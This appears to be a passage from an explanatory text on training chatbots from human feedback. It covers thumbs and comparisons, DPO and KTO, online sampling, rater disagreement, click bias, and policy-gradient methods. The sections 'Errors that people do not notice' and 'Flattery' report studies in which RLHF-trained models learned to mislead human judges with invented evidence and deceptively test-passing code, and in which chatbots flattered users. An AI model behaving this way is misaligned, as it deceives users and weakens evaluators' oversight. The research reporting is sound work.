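Thumbs do give scores an absolute level. If users approve of 95% of the replies to one kind of request and 50% of the replies to another, replies to the first kind will score higher. But the level depends on how easily users are pleased as well as on the quality of the reply. Someone who asks for a birthday poem may be easier to please than someone who asks why their tax bill has gone up. In the table's invented example, the better reply to each request scores exactly 1 higher than the other.

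| Request and reply | Score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance of winning the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem, better reply | 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Birthday poem, weaker reply | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Tax bill, better reply | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Tax bill, weaker reply | 0 | 50% | 27% |

The weaker poem receives more approval than the better explanation of the tax bill, so a company that ranked replies by thumbs alone would favor poems because they are popular. Comparisons show the same advantage for the better reply in both cases, but they can't show that people asking about tax are less satisfied.

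The missing constant does no harm when training the policy. The chatbot controls its answer but not the user's question, so only the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt matter. Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero. The absolute level is more useful for finding requests that a chatbot handles badly, although a low level may instead reflect an unpleasant subject.

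The influence of the request would also cancel out if the company had many thumbs on several replies to every prompt. Usually it has one reply to each prompt and at most one thumb, so the reward model has to learn the effect of the reply from different conversations. But it can predict thumbs well without learning that effect. In the example, a model that ignored the replies and predicted 92% approval for every poem and 62% for every tax explanation would be right on average. It would be useless for training because it would give every reply to a given prompt the same score. A comparison prevents this shortcut because both replies answer the same prompt.

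Both formulas assume that one score can represent everyone's opinion. But people disagree, and they favour qualities such as length and flattery, so even a model that predicts their labels perfectly may reward the wrong thing.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage of training. A *KL penalty* is deducted from the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, and a number β sets its strength. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to this problem:

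π\*(y | x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π\*(y | x) is the probability that the best policy gives to reply *y* after prompt *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) is the reference model's probability. Compared with the reference model, the best policy makes high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies to *x* add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because that would require a sum over every possible reply.

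DPO rearranges the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. When DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, the term appears in both scores and cancels. The remaining expression uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Training then adjusts the policy directly, so that the preferred reply gains more probability relative to the reference model than the rejected one does. The method works because adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change how the replies compare.

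With a thumb, there is no second reply to cancel Z(x). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, deal with this by measuring each reply against an estimated baseline. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method calculates an implied reward for each reply, which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

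r<sub>θ</sub> = log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)].

The subscript θ marks the policy in training. The loss for one labelled reply, in the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, is

- λ<sub>D</sub> [1 − σ(β(r<sub>θ</sub> − z₀))] after a thumbs-up
- λ<sub>U</sub> σ(β(r<sub>θ</sub> − z₀)) after a thumbs-down.

The baseline z₀ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model in general. A liked reply lowers the loss only if its implied reward rises relative to this baseline, while a disliked reply's must fall. In theory, z₀ is an average over new replies from the policy, but sampling them would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid generating any replies during training by pairing each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt, averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and using zero if the average is negative.

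β controls how quickly the loss levels off. Suppose that β is 0.1, z₀ is 1, and a reply has become 20 times as likely as it was, so that its implied reward is log 20, or about 3. The sigmoid is then σ(0.2), or 0.55. With both weights set to 1, the loss is 0.45 if the user liked the reply and 0.55 if they didn't. The reply has most influence on training when its implied reward is close to the baseline, and almost none when it is far above or below. A thumbs-down by mistake on a reply that the policy strongly favours therefore does little damage. The disadvantage is that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

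The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub>, for desirable and undesirable replies, can compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the data contains ten dislikes for every like, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend leaving λ<sub>U</sub> at 1 and setting λ<sub>D</sub> between 10 and 15. In experiments with gambles, Kahneman and Tversky found that the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. But KTO's weights are equal by default, so they don't reproduce this aversion to losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

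### How well KTO works

KTO performed well in its developers' tests, even though a thumb appears to carry less information than a comparison. The developers used KTO and DPO to train versions of Mistral 7B, an open language model. Paid workers then compared each version's replies with answers from an existing dataset. In 214 comparisons for each method, the workers preferred the KTO model's reply 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. When GPT-4 judged instead, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

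In a test on another dataset, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%. But on TydiQA, a test of answering questions in several languages, KTO scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best for every purpose. They expect DPO to work better when the comparisons are clean and consistent, and recommend KTO when the feedback is already given as thumbs up or thumbs down.

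All of these results came from datasets of comparisons, not real thumbs. The researchers labelled each preferred reply desirable and each rejected reply undesirable. They checked that KTO wasn't relying on the pairs, and it still outperformed DPO when they kept only one reply per prompt, and when they discarded 90% of the desirable replies for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But the labels still recorded which of two replies to the same prompt was better. A birthday poem was as likely to be labelled undesirable as an explanation of a tax bill, so the request didn't help predict the label.

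With real users, ratings would also depend on the user and the request. KTO's baseline can't correct for an easily pleased user, because every example in a batch shares the same z₀. Training could therefore reinforce a mediocre poem and discourage a good explanation of a tax bill. The experiments show that KTO can learn from single labels, but not how well it separates the quality of a reply from the nature of the request.

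### Is this still reinforcement learning?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents DPO as a way to train on preferences "without reinforcement learning". *OffSeeker* (2026), which applies DPO to programs that do research on the web, calls it "a widely used offline RL method". *Offline* here means that the policy learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas in *online* training it keeps producing new ones.

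Both descriptions are defensible. DPO's formula comes from the solution to a reinforcement learning problem, and offline reinforcement learning is an established branch of the field. But a policy trained with DPO or KTO never takes an action and learns from the result. In that respect, this is closer to training a spam filter on labelled emails than to training the CartPole agent.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run without trial and error. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO, the algorithm long associated with RLHF, on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred reply and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings. The algorithm's name is therefore not a reliable guide to how a chatbot learned. It matters more whether the chatbot benefits from writing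 new replies during training.

### Does sampling during training help?

In theory, training a separate reward model shouldn't help if it learns from the same comparisons as the policy. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and the replies it scores later add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then optimising against it leads to the same policy as training on the comparisons directly. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

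In practice, online training usually works better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that found this advantage, although the paper that introduced DPO reported results similar to or better than PPO's. Most such comparisons change the algorithm as well as the data, so Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both kinds of training, on the task of writing short summaries. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the offline policy.

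The online version was clearly better. Its advantage, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers trained both versions on smaller and smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. Both versions used the same number of training steps, so that couldn't account for the result. Nearly tripling the number of examples made almost no difference, so the new replies probably didn't help simply by adding data. Online training also improved the offline policy when all the data came from a single model, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on the reward model benefiting from the variety of the original dataset.

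Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while finding one requires the right decision at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. Sampling then uses computing power to find replies that the judge scores highly, and the policy learns from those.

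If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited the summaries to two words, online training improved the results by only about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the preference labels with a score that counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the right order. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training did not improve the results on this task, although another round of offline training improved them slightly.

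The evidence is good for summaries but thin for other tasks, because all the experiments used summarisation. They also used only one family of language models, and in the two-word test GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results. Two words may also leave little room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage for long conversations and for agents that must plan many steps ahead, but did not test either.

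Other researchers emphasise *coverage*, meaning whether the training data contains replies like those the best policy would write. An offline dataset may contain few of them, and a policy that improves as it samples can supply more. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that sampling matters most when the best policy is far from the reference model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a well-designed sampling method, fixed before training begins, can ensure nearly optimal coverage in every later round. This suggests that part of the advantage of online training comes from the choice of data, which offline methods could also improve. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that online training often does better but defends further work on offline methods that go beyond DPO.

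Sampling also limits what a policy can learn, because the policy learns only from replies it produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes online preference training mainly as a way to reshape what a model already does, with less effect on the range of things it can do.

Online and offline training also overlap. The OffSeeker team chose DPO to avoid the cost of online training, but it first had its model attempt each task several times. Another language model scored the attempts, and the team used the best and worst to make about 21,000 training pairs. The model therefore learned from its own attempts, as in online training, but it made them all before DPO began.

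A round of new replies can help even without new human judgements, as Swamy and colleagues showed with an old reward model. However, Christiano and colleagues found that agents could go wrong when all the comparisons came from the start of training, in tests where a program answered from the true reward in place of a person. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on almost endlessly. The reward model had not been trained on any judgements of the agent's later behaviour. Lambert says the best comparisons for training a chatbot are between replies from the current family of models, though he adds that the evidence for this is not well documented.

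Thumbs from users have an advantage here because people rate replies from the chatbot they are using. If a company trains the next version on those ratings, even with an offline method such as KTO, the product as a whole learns by trial and error. The chatbot replies to users, they rate some of the replies, and the policy changes when the company releases an update. A CartPole agent can go through thousands of such cycles in minutes, while a chatbot trained this way completes one per release.

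## What a thumb measures and what it misses

A simulator's score can measure the wrong thing, as it did in CoastRunners, but it is always available and consistent. Most chatbot replies get no thumb, and two people who read the same reply may disagree about it. A thumb also records only whether a reply pleased someone when they read it, even though the reply may have been wrong or bad for them.

### How often people agree

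OpenAI measured disagreement among raters when it built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies to each prompt. They agreed on which of two replies was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A second group, whose rankings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

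OpenAI also tested how well reward models could predict these choices. It divided the contractors into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors in the fifth group with 69.6%.

An accuracy of 72% sounds poor, but no reward model can match every rater when the raters disagree. Suppose that a share *p* of raters prefers the more popular reply in a pair. Two raters chosen at random then agree with probability

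p² + (1 − p)².

If *p* is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that *p* is about 0.84, so a perfect predictor of the popular choice would match an individual rater 84% of the time. But if the raters are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect predictor would match an individual rater only 72.6% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models were therefore at most about 11 percentage points below the best possible accuracy, and may have been very close to it.

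Later measurements of agreement are similar. Students who compared pairs of replies for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, so agreement depends partly on what raters are judging.

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days. In 68% of 75 comparisons, they preferred the same reply both times. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the paper tested its models only on the strong preferences because the slight ones were so unreliable. A company that collects thumbs can't separate the two, because a thumb doesn't record how strongly the user felt.

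*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for the same problem in existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts are not identical.

Careless errors do limited damage. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer reply A, but one rater in ten chooses at random. Reply A still wins 77% of the comparisons, and with enough comparisons the reward model will learn to rank it higher.

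Differences in taste don't average out this way. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which raters had split and found that they often wanted different lengths or layouts, or disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse a request. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a reward model trained on their comparisons will score the short answer slightly higher, and a policy that always picks the highest score will give everyone the short answer. Collecting more labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't change this outcome.

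### Who clicks

Unlike a rater, who has to judge every task they accept, a user can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which only a small fraction of users leave feedback, either because a reply delighted them or, far more often, because something went wrong. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because whether a label exists depends on the quality it is supposed to measure.

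Differences in who clicks can make the worse reply score higher, as an invented example shows. People show a chatbot a business plan that contains a serious mistake. The company tests two replies on 10,000 people each, one that points out the mistake and one that praises the plan. The correction satisfies 7,000 people and the flattery satisfies 6,000, so the correction is better even by the users' own standards. But few people give a correction a thumbs-up, and those who resent it are quick to give it a thumbs-down. Flattered people readily click thumbs-up, while those who see through the flattery mostly don't click at all.

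| | Honest correction | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 70 (1% of them) | 300 (5% of them) |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 300 (10% of them) | 80 (2% of them) |
| Positive share of all clicks | 19% | 79% |

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is the product of two other ratios:

(satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (click rate of the satisfied / click rate of the dissatisfied).

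This is 7/3 × 1/10, or 0.23, for the correction and 6/4 × 5/2, or 3.75, for the flattery. The company wants to know the first factor, which is higher for the correction. The second factor reflects only people's readiness to click, and it is 25 times as large for the flattery.

A low click rate doesn't change the ranking if it affects both replies equally. If satisfied readers of the flattery had also clicked 1% of the time and dissatisfied readers 10%, only 13% of its clicks would have been positive, and the correction would have ranked higher. The ranking reverses because a reply's content affects which readers click.

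A reward model trained on these clicks would rank the flattery above the correction, which is the wrong order. The formula for thumbs treats σ(r) as the chance of a thumbs-up, so the correction would score −1.5 and the flattery 1.3. Showing each reply to ten million people would not change these scores, but it would make the company more confident in them.

Statisticians can correct for unrepresentative samples. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on *post-stratification*, which divides the population into groups, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups by their true size. If programmers make up 10% of users but 40% of those who click, their clicks count for less. For one chatbot cited in the paper, the estimated share of good output rose from 34% to 83% after correction.

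But weighting alone would not correct the feedback in the business-plan example. Weighting assumes that the people who click resemble the others in their group, and here satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates even if they are otherwise identical. The company would need outside information about those rates. It could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, and follow up until most of them answered.

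### Errors that people do not notice

Even if every user gave feedback, they could reward only what they can judge. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule usually does so because they don't know the rule. They can tell whether the explanation is clear and confident, so they may give a thumbs-up to a clear, confident explanation that is wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this worse, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers trained each model with PPO, then asked people to judge its output from before and after this training, without telling them which was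 which. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and choose between replies from two models. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

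| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first case, people misjudged outputs 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than random guessing.

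The models' outputs had become harder to check. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read but tended to pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

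A control experiment suggests that the cause was the reward rather than the algorithm. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models gave more correct outputs, and their mistakes fooled people far less often.

The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks chosen because they are hard to judge quickly. The programming result also relies on simulated human judgement, although the simulated verdicts matched the students' almost as closely as the students' matched one another. But the findings probably extend to thumbs, because the people in the experiment judged one output at a time and the effect appeared even when the reward came from ordinary users' comparisons. A typical user also spends far less than three minutes on a reply and earns nothing for being right.

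Researchers have looked at helping the judges with another language model, which can criticise the answer, write tests for a program, or argue the opposing side in a debate. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work had not tested whether such help exposes subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

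### Flattery

People also approve of replies that agree with them, a problem that became public in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, and an early study of it was *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues (2023). Wen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people approve of flawed replies when the replies are sycophantic, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. They add that Sharma and colleagues told the model to deceive people when testing whether it could mislead them.

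*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on users. The researchers first found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the chatbots still sided with the poster in 51% of them.

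They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

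Across the three experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. These participants also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. But the replies had made them worse judges of their own behaviour. After a live chat with the sycophantic version, participants' ratings of how right they had been were 25% higher than the other group's, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

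Participants seem not to have recognised the flattery. Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reports that they rated the sycophantic and critical versions as equally objective. The chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked about pretending to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, the chatbot called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship.

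In these experiments, as with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, each participant judged one kind of reply and never saw the alternative. Someone who read both, as in a comparison, might have noticed that one left out the other person's side of the story, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

They did not train a chatbot on these ratings either, so their experiments did not test their claim that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic, though the inference is reasonable. Their design also had no neutral reply, so part of the difference in ratings may come from users disliking criticism rather than liking praise. This hardly matters for a reward model, since either would lead it to score the sycophantic reply above the critical one.

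### Raters and users

A company can tell its raters not to reward flattery, but it can't instruct its users in the same way. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI instructs its raters. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants in each, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. Under their instructions, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Internal documents show that the company uses the project to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

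Written guidelines make the company's idea of a good reply part of the reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and avoiding harm when they evaluated the finished model. The same person could therefore prefer different replies under the two sets of instructions without changing their mind about either reply. Guidelines can also be unclear. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a summary of the 404 Media investigation, one Project Lily reviewer complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another.

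Pay gives raters a reason to read replies they would otherwise ignore, but it can also reward speed. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, but conditions elsewhere can be harsher. A Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* describes a rater of Google's AI products who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and had panic attacks under the pressure.

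Some raters don't do the work themselves. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI to do their reviews. Their employers find this hard to police, and one internal document tells supervisors not to rely on AI-detection software because it doesn't work well enough. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

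That contractor doubted whether it made much difference, and was probably right if such behaviour is rare. Suppose again that 80% of honest raters prefer reply A. If one rater in ten always picks the reply they think is worse, A still wins 74% of the time. Raters who hand their judgement to a chatbot may do more harm, because many of them could submit the same chatbot's preferences, and their errors then wouldn't cancel out.

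Even a conscientious rater has to guess what the user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misread the intention behind it. Paid raters also don't necessarily check the facts. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, and infers that other teams probably do.

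The main argument for learning from users' clicks is that users know what they meant. They judge replies to their own requests, in their own language and for their own purposes. By contrast, more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. Differences in taste also matter less when each person judges a reply meant for them. Someone who wanted a short answer is right to reject a long one, even if most raters would have preferred the long one.

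Users can sometimes test a reply in ways that no rater can. Someone who asked why their bread did not rise can follow the advice and bake another loaf, and a programmer can run the suggested code in the system where they need it. But if users click a thumb right after reading the reply, before they try the advice, it reflects only how plausible the advice sounded. A company that wanted to know whether the advice worked would have to ask again later.

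Training on users' clicks also changes whose preferences count. A company chooses its raters, and OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Users decide for themselves whether to give feedback, and someone who clicks a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who clicks once unless the company sets a limit. OpenAI limited the prompts it used to train InstructGPT to 200 per user.

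In Project Lily, paid contractors judge replies to real users' requests. This avoids the bias that arises because only some users click, provided that the company picks conversations without regard to whether the user left feedback. But the contractors still have to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI occasionally shows them a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the person lives. Giving contractors more of the context they need to judge a reply as the user would therefore means giving up more of the user's privacy.

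## One reply as an episode

A rater, a user or a reward model judges a chatbot's reply only once, after the last token. A game of Go also ends in a single result, and AlphaGo Zero used value estimates and a long search to connect that result with individual moves. A much simpler method often works for chatbot training because a text episode has an unusual structure.

### One action or five hundred

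The simpler description treats the whole reply as one action. The prompt is the state, the model produces a reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. This is a *contextual bandit*, a problem with one decision per episode, in which the action earns a reward but does not affect the next situation. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and the "context" is what the gambler knows before choosing a machine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses this description.

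The other description treats each token as an action. A reply of 500 tokens is then an episode of 500 steps, as long as a perfect episode of CartPole. After each step, the environment only adds the chosen token to the text.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the second description reduces to the first because the transitions are deterministic. The transitions also give the model no new information while it writes, so it could choose the whole reply in advance and do just as well. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that this holds for a single turn but not for several, because the other party's answers then become part of the state.

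A bad push in CartPole leaves the pole leaning at the next step, but a bad answer has no effect on the next prompt. The trainer can also give the model the same prompt as often as they like and get a different reply each time, since the software draws the tokens at random. They can restart halfway through a reply by feeding the first half back in. A simulator that can restore saved positions also allows this, but a physical robot doesn't. Neither does a real user, who asks once and reads one answer. The reward model makes the repetition possible by scoring replies in that user's place.

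### From a score to an update

The trainer wants to change the network so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The calculation starts from the probability of a whole reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "Hot" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "water" a probability of 0.5, the probability of "Hot water" is 0.1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

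log P(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y<sub>T</sub> | x, y₁, …, y<sub>T−1</sub>).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a reply of *T* tokens, and π is the policy. The quantity to increase is the expected reward, which adds up the reward R of every possible reply, weighted by its probability:

J = Σ P(y | x) R(x, y).

The *gradient*, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the network's internal numbers so that a quantity rises fastest. The reward of a given reply doesn't depend on those numbers, so only the probabilities change:

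∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇P(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible reply. But ∇log P equals ∇P divided by P, so ∇P can be replaced by P ∇log P:

∇J = Σ P(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log P(y | x).

This is an average over replies drawn from the model itself, and a program can estimate it by sampling a few. It samples a reply, gets its score, and moves the network in the direction R ∇log P(y | x). The method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. Because log P(y | x) is a sum over tokens, the step for the whole reply is also a sum over tokens:

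R(x, y) [∇log π(y₁ | x) + ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …].

The description with one action per token leads to the same place. In classical reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula multiplies each action's ∇log π by the return from that action onwards,

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γ r<sub>t+1</sub> + γ² r<sub>t+2</sub> + … + γ<sup>T−t</sup> r<sub>T</sub>.

If every reward except the last is zero and γ is 1, then G<sub>t</sub> equals R for every token, and the two formulas are identical. They agree for each sampled reply, not just on average. (Many implementations charge the KL penalty token by token. The two updates can then differ for a single reply, but they still agree on average.)

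The resulting update contains no term for the environment's rule. In CartPole, the probability of an episode also depends on the physics, but changing the network's weights doesn't change the physics, so the physics term has a gradient of zero. The same update therefore works for a cart and for a chatbot, and neither requires equations describing the environment.

### Why chatbots do without discounting

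With a discount factor below 1, the two descriptions no longer match. The last token of a reply would get the full reward, the one before it γ times the reward, and so on back to the start. With CartPole's discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 500-token reply would get 0.99⁴⁹⁹ of the last token's credit, or about 0.7%. Replies to hard mathematics problems can be far longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on one competition. At that length, the first token's share would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

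The first token matters because a reply that opens with "No" usually goes on to give a negative answer. Ahmadian and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's uncertainty at each position and found that it dropped most right after the first token.

Discounting would also favour short replies. At the first token, a perfect 100-token answer would be worth 0.37 and a perfect 500-token answer 0.007, although the reward model had scored them equally. A company that wants shorter answers can instead reward brevity directly and choose how much weight to give it.

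The usual arguments for discounting are weak for a single reply. A reply ends, so the sum of its rewards is finite even without discounting, and a reward at token 500 is no less certain or desirable than one at token 50. Lambert adds that the score applies to the whole reply, not to individual tokens. So Ahmadian and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 even for PPO, which treats each token as an action.

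### What PPO brought from games

REINFORCE is correct on average but noisy. Suppose that the reward model scores every reply between 5 and 7. Each sampled reply then gets a push upwards, the bad ones included, and the model improves only because the good ones get a slightly harder push. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, b, so that a reply gains probability only if it scores better than expected. The difference, R − b, is called the *advantage*. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because

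Σ P(y | x) b ∇log P(y | x) = b Σ ∇P(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The only condition is that the baseline does not depend on the reply it is compared with.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the final score from a partial reply. OpenAI Five, which was also trained with PPO, used the same kind of value function to estimate how a game was going. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far PPO relies on these predictions. At 0, PPO judges a token by whether the prediction rose or fell at the next step, which reduces noise but passes on the network's mistakes. At 1, it uses the actual final score. PPO also uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at the last round of sampling. This is a safeguard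 against large updates, since in games a single one can wreck a policy.

Training a chatbot with PPO takes a lot of memory because it may have to keep four large networks loaded at once: the chatbot, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether chatbots need these precautions. They trained the Llama model with four values of λ, and the reward it reached fell steadily as λ went from 1 down to 0 and training relied more on the value network's predictions. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. They argue that PPO's designers were guarding against the large, unstable updates that occur when a network starts from random numbers, whereas a chatbot starts from a policy that already works and changes slowly.

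### Four replies to one prompt

Because the trainer can repeat a prompt, it can sample several replies and use their average score as the baseline, which requires no extra network. Each reply's advantage is its score minus that average. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The update makes every token of the first and last replies more likely and every token of the other two less likely.

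Two common methods use variants of this calculation. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reply's score with the average score of the *other* replies, so that the baseline doesn't depend on the reply itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses the average of the whole group. Zhang's survey gives GRPO in that form, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the version that also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

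| Advantage | Reply scoring 1 | Reply scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus group average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| RLOO | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 |

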